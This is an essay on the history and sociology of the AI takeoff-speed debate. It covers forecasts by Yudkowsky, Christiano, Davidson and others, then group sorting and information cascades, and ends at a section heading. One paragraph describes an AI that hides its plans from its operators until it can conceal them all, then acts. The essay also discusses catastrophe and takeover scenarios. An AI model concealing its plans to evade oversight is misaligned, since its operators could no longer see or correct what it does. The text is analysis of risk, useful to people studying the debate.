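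They also disagreed about whether useful AI would speed up economic growth. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead". He argued that a vaccine took a day to design but much longer to get approved for sale, so designing one in an hour would change little. He also thought a company might be able to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end before regulators approved it. Christiano answered that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots and chips, and that every country was unlikely to refuse them. If Yudkowsky was right, world output would be a poor warning sign however gradually AI improved, so he was disputing Christiano's measure as well as his forecast.

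Their third disagreement was an old one about locality. Yudkowsky thought many important inventions came from places where few people were looking, and gave as examples the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He said that no other team as large as DeepMind's had been trying to build anything like it. Christiano thought AlphaGo showed what happens when a large laboratory enters a field where only individual programmers had worked. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI became dangerous, which would leave few easy gains for anyone to find alone.

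Both qualified their positions. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research and then changed their minds. Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come directly from the work most of the industry was rushing to profit from, with many firms making small improvements, although he still expected everyone to die.

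Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability to hide its plans improved smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but once it was certain of hiding all of them, it could act. Hibbard had faced a version of this problem in 2003, and it would undo much of the benefit that Garfinkel saw in gradual progress.

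### The search for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had surprised gradualists but never said beforehand what he himself expected. They tried to find a prediction they disagreed on, starting with Codex, a new OpenAI model that wrote computer code. Christiano guessed that Codex would bring in less than $10 million a year at first and that this figure would then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so he had no forecast for Christiano to bet against.

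They had more success with world growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which Yudkowsky found hard to imagine without some way around political opposition. But Yudkowsky could only win that bet when the world ended. As Alexander summed it up, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until sudden death, so no one could tell the two predictions apart before the catastrophe.

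They finally settled on mathematics. In November 2021 they gave their chances that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's post about the bet, he put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They agreed to wager credibility instead of money:

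- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted them equally should then give Yudkowsky twice the weight.
- If no AI did, Christiano had given 92% to what happened and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano would gain only about a tenth in weight.

Christiano later said that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much either way. OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on 19 July 2025, according to a comment under *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Their bet has little to do with takeoff, because an AI can win a medal early whether its skill grew smoothly or jumped. One commenter wrote after the result that they had "lost track" of which underlying models had led the two men to disagree.

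### Who changed their mind

Many people argued for a gradual takeoff after 2018, but it is hard to find any who had previously expected a hard one and said so. By 2014, Christiano and Grace both already doubted that there would be a sudden jump. Some readers who commented on Christiano's essay did change their views, though not all in the same direction. One moved towards continuous takeoff, mainly because of the section on chimpanzees. Another moved away from it because they had expected Christiano to make a stronger case. Christiano replied that people who already knew his views should move away from them about half the time when they heard his arguments. A third reader thought the essay had shifted many people's opinions significantly, which is useful as an impression but doesn't establish how many people changed their minds.

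By the spring of 2019, the gradual view seemed to some readers to be winning by default. One LessWrong user noted that Christiano and AI Impacts had published forceful criticisms of fast takeoff fourteen months earlier, and that no established researcher had written a long reply. The user asked whether this meant the debate was over, and said the lack of such a reply was leading them to give fast takeoff less weight.

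Several of the new gradualists had played no part in the 2008 debate. In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed four people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Christiano, Hanson, Shah and Adam Gleave, who like Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. A common reason for their optimism was that they expected AI to develop gradually and people to fix problems as they appeared. The interviews show that newcomers held this view, but not whether Shah and Gleave had ever held a different one.

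AI researchers outside the community had not changed their views much either. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, and AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. Both times, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level. Müller and Bostrom had found the same figure in 2012 and 2013, though they defined human level differently.

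The 2021 exchange, on the other hand, moved some of its audience towards Yudkowsky. LessWrong user Rafael Harth polled readers on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky), and the median rose from 5 to 7. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the probability of a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about 4%, to 69%. Alexander declared Christiano the winner "absolutely" and Yudkowsky "directionally". His verdict fits Metaculus better than the poll, which ended on Yudkowsky's side. Alexander came away convinced that the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight. Ngo had reported moving slightly towards very fast takeoff while writing his critique.

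Yudkowsky still disagreed with the gradualists. He said he had been wrong about 2015 to 2020, but only because events had differed from Hanson's forecasts even more than he had expected.

Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. He gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance, which surprised Alexander when Christiano told him. In a comment on the 2023 post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano raised this to 40 or 50% by his own definition of a fast takeoff, but his probability for a truly sudden jump had fallen below 10%.

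The two changes are compatible, as his example in the same comment helps to show. In it, AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and human output stays at 100.

- AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI produced only about 1, so the total rose from 101 to 200 in the meantime. With a little ordinary growth added, that is a complete four-year doubling, and the takeoff is just slow enough to count as slow.
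- AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling now comes when AI goes from 12.5 to 125, which takes the total from 112.5 to 225. In the four years before that, output had risen by only about an eighth. The takeoff counts as fast.

Both curves are continuous, but the second climbs more steeply, so a person can become more confident both that progress is continuous and that it will count as fast under Christiano's test. Christiano expected several things to slow the real process, including the need for new computers and for work that AI and people do better together. He also thought AI companies might speed it up by putting most of their AI labour into AI research long before machines did much of the world's other work.

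### Forecasts from 2023 to 2025

Some researchers tried to replace world output with a measure closer to AI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had argued against Christiano's use of world output in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cared more about when people would lose the ability to change the outcome, which might happen before AI had much effect on growth.

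In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He estimated how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms) the second would need than the first, and then how quickly developers would get it. If the gap were a factor of 10,000, for example, and effective compute grew tenfold each year, closing it would take four years, or less if AI sped up the research along the way.

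Davidson's central estimate was that takeoff would last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. He gave takeoff roughly a 10% chance of lasting less than three months, 25% of lasting less than a year and 80% of lasting less than ten years, and stressed that these numbers were not robust. Alexander discussed the report in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* and regretted having called such a takeoff slow. He compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

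In 2025 Davidson and others at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson framed the question in terms of *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when total research effort doubles. If AIs do all the research, better software also means more research. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software then takes about 11% less time than the one before and progress accelerates, while with an *r* of 0.8 each takes about 19% longer and progress slows. Hanson had asked in 1998 whether the work gets harder faster than the workers improve, and *r* puts that question in a form researchers can try to measure. Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than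 one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues described a faster takeoff in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In this scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in early 2027, automates the rest of AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Each model helps to build the next, so the takeoff is quick but doesn't happen in a single leap. It is also fairly local, since one American company leads and a Chinese project follows some months behind.

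Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. They argue mainly that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals, a problem that a slower takeoff would not solve by itself. Yudkowsky had taken the same position in 2021. He imagined one AI doubling world output by persuading voters to accept open borders and more housing, and another AI ending the world four years later. He wrote, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." A critic could therefore persuade him that takeoff would be gradual without changing his view of the danger.

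Others expected AGI to take much longer. In April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had previously run the research group Epoch AI, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to the episode's listing, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. They emphasised that progress would depend heavily on more hardware and on complementary innovations.

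### Different starting and finishing lines

These estimates look like answers to one question, but each measures something different.

| Forecast | Starting point | Finishing point | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles in four years | World output doubles in one year | About two in three that the slower doubling comes first |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | About three years |
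| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI matches the best programmers | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | No fixed level | 60% that three years' progress takes under one |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025 | None | AGI | 2045 or later |

Erdil and Besiroglu gave a date but no duration, so someone could accept their date and still expect the takeoff to last a week. The others gave durations or an order of events, but Davidson measured from a point when people still do most of the work, while *AI 2027* measured from a point when machines already write code as well as anyone. A takeoff that lasts three years by Davidson's measure could last less than one by the measure in *AI 2027*.

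The same events can also get opposite labels. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is fairly continuous, as Christiano expected, but it is fast by his definition because world output has no time to double over four years beforehand. LessWrong's editors, who set the limit for a hard takeoff at months, could call it hard, while Yudkowsky, who spoke of weeks or hours in 2008, might have called it slow. In 2018, one of Christiano's critics summarised MIRI's position as being that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its invention, which is longer than Davidson's central estimate.

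By 2025 some people were using "slow takeoff" for events that had already begun. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, Patel remarked on "how normal the slow takeoff feels". He was referring to the idea of investing 1% of GDP in AI, which he would have expected to feel like a bigger deal. It is too early to classify that period under Christiano's definition, because world output had not doubled within four years, let alone within one.

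## Sorting: who joined, who left and who was hired

Opinion shifted towards gradual takeoff after 2018, yet hardly anyone who had expected a hard takeoff announced a change of mind. Much of the shift came from new people joining the debate. Changes in membership could also have shifted opinion the other way between 1998 and 2010. If people who already expected a hard takeoff were the most likely to join SL4, work for the Singularity Institute and stay after a quarrel, those groups would have seemed increasingly convinced even if no member changed their mind.

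An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 people take an interest in future technology, and 200 of them (20%) expect a hard takeoff. If 30% of these believers and 5% of the others join a new mailing list, it will have 60 believers and 40 others, so believers make up 60% of its members. If half of the others then get bored and leave, believers make up 75%. If the 20 who remain post half as often as the believers do, about six messages in seven come from believers. A historian reading the archive would see something close to a consensus, although nobody had changed their mind.

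The same calculation works for other numbers if we use odds. Believers start at odds of 1 to 4, and joining at six times the rate of everyone else turns this into 6 to 4. To make up 95% of a group, they would have to join at 76 times the rate. An organisation with five jobs to fill can be that selective, but an open mailing list hardly can. Sorting doesn't explain where the first 200 people got their opinion in either case.

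In December 2007, a little over a year after banning Loosemore from SL4, Yudkowsky published "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", an Overcoming Bias essay about how groups change when people leave. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that groups behave similarly after a setback. When a cult's prophecy fails, the more sceptical members leave first, and without them to restrain the fanatics, the group's average belief becomes more extreme. He advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once they have gone, the next most moderate member becomes the oddball.

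The essay relies on anecdotes, and it partly describes influence rather than sorting, since people who stop hearing objections may also grow more confident. Departures would push a group towards belief in a hard takeoff only if the people who left doubted it more than those who stayed. Nobody recorded what the people who left SL4 thought about takeoff.

### Networks with a small centre

Sociologists had been studying how people enter and leave intellectual groups since the 1960s. Diana Crane looked for "invisible colleges", informal networks of productive researchers who keep in touch across institutions and are central to their field. In one case, she sent questionnaires to a group of rural sociologists who worked on agricultural innovations, found out whose work they had drawn on, and traced the direct and indirect links between them.

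According to *Diana Crane* (2011), a summary of the study, eight of these researchers had published more than ten papers in the area, 11 between four and ten, and 33 fewer than four. The other 95, about two-thirds of the 147, had written something and then moved on. The eight most productive were at the centre of the network because they supervised students, wrote papers with many of the others and influenced people they had never met. Crane's later book also covered mathematicians, and Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, quotes her conclusion that a few scientists in each area did much of the recruiting and influencing. She thought a field's consensus might start with them and spread outwards.

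The mailing lists may well have followed a similar pattern. About 2,000 people posted to the Extropians list over roughly eight years, but Hanson and Yudkowsky appear in many of the takeoff threads. If most subscribers came and went, a list could become known for the views of a few permanent members.

But "recruiting and influencing" are two different mechanisms, and Crane's data cannot separate them because they don't show what recruits believed before they joined. Looking back in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989), she called her data "very limited" and noted that the studies had examined their subjects at a single point in time. They had also focused much more on how scientists communicated than on what they told each other.

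Crane contrasted invisible colleges with "schools", whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically, and compared schools to religious sects that quickly expel members who deviate. Harvey explains that a school can start its own journal to avoid outside referees. The people around the Singularity Institute resembled a school in some ways. They published mostly on their own websites, and LessWrong's readers worked through Yudkowsky's old posts together, one a day. But Hanson, the group's best-known critic, started the blog on which its leader, Yudkowsky, wrote, and a sect would not normally allow that.

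### Whose doubts counted

Groups also sort people by deciding whose objections deserve an answer. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists describe science in ways that exclude their rivals. One of his cases was John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for science. Tyndall described science as useful and based on observation when his rivals were clergymen, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when they were engineers. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was being dishonest, since science fits both descriptions.

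Another of Gieryn's cases is George Combe, who promoted phrenology in early 19th-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. Anatomists objected that phrenology's theories were too vague to test and that Combe appealed to the public over the heads of experts. Combe replied that the experts could not judge fairly, because most of them had already expressed contempt for phrenology. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Boundary work can keep out bad ideas as well as good ones, so finding it in a dispute doesn't show who was right.

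A LessWrong discussion from about 2010 gives a small example concerning takeoff. A reader argued that Hanson, with his estimate of under 1%, was at one extreme among writers who were skilled at reasoning and had no large personal stake in the answer, which ruled out people who had spent years trying to build a general AI. Someone who was evidently Hanson replied that most economists he had talked to were much more sceptical than he was. He added that a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, had reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The reader answered that one should first check whether an economist or philosopher had learned the basics of the relevant fields. Hanson objected that this seemed to exclude "everyone who isn't an AGI amateur like you".

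Both of the reader's conditions are reasonable, since people who have spent a career on AI have a stake in its being safe, and an economist may know little about software. But together they exclude most of the well-informed sceptics along with the ill-informed ones, much as Tyndall used two descriptions against two sets of rivals. Another participant defended some threshold of knowledge, giving the example of critics who insist that AI will never do something it can already do. That threshold is much narrower and would not have excluded Hanson's economists as a group.

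Yudkowsky seems to have applied a similar standard. In another exchange on the site, he evidently told Hanson that he knew of no other academic, apart from Bostrom and his colleagues, who had even tried to consider the arguments. He added that, as far as he knew, Bostrom didn't particularly disagree with him. This may have been true, and people who haven't read an argument haven't refuted it. But if only people who have studied the case closely count as experts, and mostly people who find it promising study it, the experts will tend to agree.

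Academics also kept their distance from the community. The panel that Hanson cited wrote of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", which suggests that it did not see them as colleagues with a different forecast. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics wrote off researchers worried about existential risk as "very fringe". An AI professor who ignored the subject in 2005 would not have joined SL4 in the first place. This dismissal probably kept more sceptics out of the conversation than any ban did, without any action by the community.

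### Ten participants

If sorting explains the agreement, individuals should have held their views before they joined and kept them for years. The table covers ten people from the lists and blogs. The 2008 entries show what Hanson, Yudkowsky and their guests wrote during the debate on Overcoming Bias.

| Person | Early dated view | Later dated view | View and membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1998: an AI could pass through the human range almost at once | 2008: weeks or hours; 2013: still defends a hard takeoff, but calls the size of the returns an open problem | Held it before SL4 and the institute existed |
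| Hanson | 1998: gradual, with spurts | 2008: under 1% for one AI suddenly overpowering everyone; 2014: still doubtful | Held it before he started Overcoming Bias |
| Bostrom | 1998: possibly a very short time | 2011: "fairly rapidly"; 2014: fast or moderate likely | Held it before he founded his Oxford institute |
| Sandberg | 1998: one group far ahead is unlikely; no duration | 2010: no good model exists; no forecast | Held his view on locality before he joined Bostrom's institute |
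| More | 1998: years or longer | Not established | Had already co-founded the Extropy Institute |
| Goertzel | 2002: perhaps some time with talking AIs before a takeoff | 2003: semi-hard; 2010: hard is possible; 2011: hard is very likely for his own design; 2014: a few years | Already on SL4 |
| Anissimov | 2010: rapid | Not established | Already worked for the Singularity Institute |
| Shulman | 2008: brain emulations could produce a local takeoff; no forecast | Not established | Already close to the institute |
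| Finney | Not established | Not established | Extropian, then an early Overcoming Bias contributor |
| Broderick | 1998: steep eventually, but nobody knows the slope | 2013: the same comment, reprinted | Not established |

Only Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom and Goertzel have two or more dated forecasts to compare. The first three hardly changed their views. Goertzel changed his emphasis several times, but his views mostly stayed between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's.

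Bostrom's entry for 2011 comes from *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011), an abstract suggesting that AI comparable to humans might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Anna Salamon worked for the Singularity Institute, so the phrase may be hers. Muehlhauser and Salamon published a paper with the same subtitle in 2012, without Bostrom. His absence may have had nothing to do with the argument, and his 2014 book reached a similar conclusion.

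If sorting explains the communities' views, their members' opinions should have stayed steady. Yudkowsky already believed in a hard takeoff in 1998, before he had colleagues at the institute, and Hanson was already sceptical before Overcoming Bias. But all three may have formed their views some years earlier, on the Extropians list or while reading Good and Vinge. The public archive lacks roughly the first five years of the list, and there is no dated forecast by any of the ten from before they first read it. Their steady opinions after 1998 are therefore equally compatible with someone having persuaded them in, say, 1995.

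The ten are also a poor sample because all of them were prominent, and people who defend an opinion in public for a decade have more reason than most to keep it. Two less prominent people did report changing their minds, which sorting alone doesn't explain. The memoirist who followed Yudkowsky to his smaller list eventually became convinced that AI would be dangerous by default, and Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's view for years before he gave it up.

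The best-known dissenters also stayed, although sorting should have led them to leave. Hanson was still debating Yudkowsky in 2011, and Goertzel was still advising the institute when he attacked its central argument. Even if sorting occurred among ordinary subscribers, it did not affect the people who posted most.

### Recruits and fellows

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offered an account of how groups with unorthodox ideas grow. They drew on case studies of movements that had succeeded and of some that had not, and put forward four propositions:

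- A movement is more likely to start when people of high status in a field are unhappy with its main tendencies.
- It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources such as money, jobs and prestige.
- It does better the more places it has where members can spend time with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on members presenting its ideas in a way that matches the concerns of people in the field.

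The institute's director took an interest in this work. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, summarised the propositions and described them as only a starting point. In the interview, Frickel said the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. He thought the winning ideas are those whose supporters build networks and alliances, although he accepted that a movement also needs new ideas. He also warned that case studies, which supply most of the evidence, are not designed to produce general conclusions.

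The first proposition fits the early takeoff community badly. Yudkowsky was an unknown teenager when he wrote his first case for a hard takeoff, and scholars such as Bostrom and Chalmers gave the subject academic standing only later. The third fits much better, because the Extropians list, SL4, the Singularity Summit and LessWrong were all places where potential recruits could meet members for months before committing to anything. The fourth also fits, since Bostrom and Chalmers presented the ideas to academics in terms of existential risk and as arguments with numbered premises.

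But none of the propositions is about what a movement believes. A group that expected a soft takeoff could have used the same methods, and other transhumanist organisations did. Kurzweil was far better known than anyone at the institute, and many more people read about his smooth curves than about seed AI. So the theory may help explain why the institute grew, but not why its ideas included a hard takeoff.

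Sorting should be strongest in hiring, because employers choose whom they take on. The LessWrong reader who called Hanson's view extreme reported that all the institute's full-time staff and volunteers they knew gave a hard takeoff a much higher probability than Hanson did. Everyone at a workshop held after the previous year's Singularity Summit had wanted brain emulation to arrive before other kinds of general AI, which the reader took mainly as a sign that they feared a hard takeoff. The reader acknowledged that the institute's own people had probably chosen whom to invite.

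The commenter was 49, described no professional stake in the question, and agreed with the institute, even though it had rejected their application to become a visiting fellow and then their offer to work for free. The comment is more credible in one respect, because the commenter had nothing to gain by flattering the staff. The rejections also show that believing in the danger was not enough to get a place there.

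The comment is weak evidence of a consensus. Someone who gave a hard takeoff a 5% chance would have put it at more than five times Hanson's figure and still thought it very unlikely. The workshop is even weaker evidence. Another reader pointed out that a moderately clever AI could do a lot of damage without a hard takeoff, so people might prefer emulations for other reasons. The first reader relied on impressions from long conversations with Yudkowsky and two other people who had been at the workshop.

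A third participant in the discussion gave the best short account of what was probably happening. People who found a hard takeoff plausible were more likely to want to work for the institute, and once there they would hear more arguments for it than against it. In a small office, an outsider would find it almost impossible to separate the effect of sorting from the effect of hearing mostly one side.

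The institute did let in people who disagreed. It advertised its fellowships to LessWrong's readers in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, and the forum copy links to comments from December 2009. One visiting fellow was Grace, who later led AI Impacts. According to the same LessWrong discussion, she thought a hard takeoff very unlikely, had explained why on her blog, and had travelled to Washington, D.C., to learn from Hanson. Hanson also visited the house where the fellows lived. When someone there mentioned his estimate of under 1%, he doubted he had ever given it, although he had done so on his blog in 2008.

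Advertising on LessWrong filtered who applied. Someone who applied in 2010 had probably read a good deal of Yudkowsky's writing, and people who found it silly were unlikely to apply. But reading it may also have changed some applicants' minds before they met the staff. A survey asking new fellows on their first day what they had believed before they found the site could have separated this effect from the filtering, but there is no sign that anyone ran one.

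### Donors

Donations could sort beliefs in much the same way. An organisation that depends on gifts attracts donors who find its argument convincing, which gives it a reason not to abandon that argument. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) reviewed the institute's finances. Its writer, who had no affiliation with the institute and had never given it money, decided to examine them after reading about the visiting fellows and a "Rationality Boot Camp". Accounts can show what the institute spent, but not whether its donors expected a takeoff to last days or decades. The reader in the LessWrong discussion was guessing when they counted the investor Peter Thiel among people worried about AI because he had given the institute money.

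The most consequential outside view came from a possible funder, Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised both the institute's arguments and its competence. Muehlhauser responded that he generally agreed the complaints were either correct or ones that the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky saw this response as a significant point in the institute's favour. The institute's willingness to review a draft of the criticism and concede much of it suggests that it was not looking only for agreement.

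Karnofsky later helped to run Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest philanthropic donor and commissioned Davidson's report on takeoff speeds, a careful study of takeoffs slower than the one Yudkowsky had described. Its support for this work is a reason to doubt that funding sustained the belief in a hard takeoff after about 2015, though we can infer little from it about the years when the institute depended on a few enthusiasts.

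### Studies of the later field

Several researchers have since studied AI safety as a community. Their work bears on sorting, although all of it concentrates on later years. One group of scholars argues that effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good), longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job building language models.

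The student's career shows how sorting and influence work together. She joins because she is already worried, the reading shapes what she worries about, and the career advice places her among people who have read the same books. But the account is qualitative, so it can't show how many students arrived with an opinion about takeoff and how many formed one after joining.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted collaborations instead. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 keywords from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers. They built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and classified each as safety, ethics or mixed.

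By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. When they shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random, they almost never got such a high figure. A small number of well-connected people linked the two camps, and the share rose to 90.7% after Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most connections.

The main figure of 83.1% calls for caution. Just over half of the 4,564 authors were "mixed", so the two camps may be less separate than that figure suggests. People also write papers with others who work on the same topic, so a high figure need not mean that anyone avoids the other side. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, which make up much of the writing AI safety researchers use to communicate with each other. Most importantly here, the study would count both people who expected a hard takeoff and people who did not as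 "safety", so it did not measure the split between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

A Transformer article describes how the field recruits today. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a research team, found it "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to assess a stranger. To become a member of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher has to win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. People in the field defend these habits by saying that conferences are too slow, good people are scarce and a tight network lets researchers share results quickly. Critics in the article answer that people in such a network can mistake groupthink for truth, and both sides could be right. The institute was much smaller in 2005. Judging from how small groups behave now, it probably had even more reason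 to hire people it knew.

The broadest attempt at a history is a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, which a LessWrong author published in 2026. It lists each event's year, actor, research direction and source. Work on foundations and strategy, which includes most thinking about takeoff, falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. This fits the idea that an influx of engineers and policy specialists made the older group of theorists a smaller share of the community, which would change the balance of opinion even if no one changed their mind.

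But the 67% for the first period is only six of nine events, and the compiler warned that the counts also reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. The table begins five years after the founding of SL4 and nine years before Bostrom's book, and it records organisations, grants and papers, not opinions. It shows almost no money in the field before 2014, although donations had been funding the Singularity Institute for years by then.

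## Influence: deference, cascades and group discussion

For years Tomasik leaned towards Yudkowsky's view of AI out of respect for him. Sorting cannot explain this, so influence evidently shaped the views of at least one person. It is much harder to tell how many others formed their views this way, and whether this spread belief in a hard takeoff. Researchers in several fields have studied how influence can produce agreement, and their models and experiments suggest what to look for in an archive.

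### Copying choices without seeing the reasons

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, even though each is acting reasonably. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how easily one can start. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and each person gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. They answer in turn, seeing the earlier answers but not the hints behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of later work, calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

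- Ann has only her own hint, so she follows it, and everyone can work out what it was.
- Bob gives the same answer as Ann if his hint agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
- Carol sees that Ann and Bob both answered yes, but her own hint says no.

Carol can compare how likely Ann's hint, Bob's answer and her own hint would be if the right answer were yes and if it were no. If it is yes, Ann had a 70% chance of getting a yes hint, Bob had an 85% chance of answering yes (70% from his hint, plus half of the other 30% from the coin), and Carol had a 30% chance of getting a no hint. If it is no, those chances are 30%, 65% and 70%.

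Yes: 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785

No: 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365

The probability of yes is therefore 0.1785 / (0.1785 + 0.1365), or about 57%, and Carol should answer yes despite her hint. She would also have answered yes if her hint had pointed to yes, so her answer gives the next person no new information. That person is in the same position as Carol and also answers yes whatever their hint, as does everyone afterwards.

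The same numbers give the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is yes. Ann and Bob both answer no with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, and both answer yes with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, their answers cancel out, and Carol starts afresh as Ann did. Each fresh start has the same odds, so the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is

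0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25

Ann alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand people in a queue do barely better than one. A majority vote among eleven people who each followed their own hint would be wrong about 8% of the time.

All this depends on people seeing each other's choices but not their reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people could also see the earlier hints, a long enough run of contrary hints would turn the group around. The mailing lists were closer to this second situation, because Hanson, More and Yudkowsky explained their reasons at length and anyone who disagreed could explain why. A cascade is more plausible among people who saw only the conclusions, such as donors who noticed that others were donating, or LessWrong readers who saw a post's vote count before reading it.

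After a cascade, many people should agree without being able to say why. Their agreement should also be fragile, because everyone is relying on the first two or three people, whose weak evidence can be outweighed by modest public news. Agreement alone isn't enough to identify a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* distinguishes a cascade from herding, in which people merely make the same choice, perhaps because they all have good evidence for it.

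The closest thing to a cascade in these records concerns timelines, the dates by which people expect advanced AI. In a comment on Clarke (2022), *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the forum user Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 over a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said many smart people they trusted were saying so. He then talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning. Gaensbauer no longer remembered what the threshold was, but he remembered that Hassabis was proved right about a year later.

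In a milder example from 2019, a LessWrong user gave fast takeoff less weight because nobody had written a long reply to Christiano. The inference was reasonable but misleading, since Yudkowsky still disagreed with him.

In laboratory experiments, people start cascades less readily than the theory predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 analysis of many such experiments, which found that participants follow their own information more often than they should. A later reanalysis found the same bias, but smaller.

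Their own experiment, with 606 participants, suggests that copying can even help. Participants guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, when six out of ten were the majority colour. Each saw one ball drawn per round, for twenty rounds. In one version, everyone in a group of eight could see all eight draws. The others' guesses then added no information about the urn, but participants still guessed better when they could see them. They relied on those guesses almost only when the draws were nearly balanced, presumably because others had sometimes counted more carefully.

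The evidence about takeoff was sparse and mixed, so one would expect people to rely on each other's judgement there too. In the experiment, when participants saw the others' guesses but not their draws, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. If people mostly watch each other, doubling the number who agree adds little evidence. The participants also received new evidence every round, whereas members of SL4 never observed a takeoff.

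### Deference to well-known thinkers

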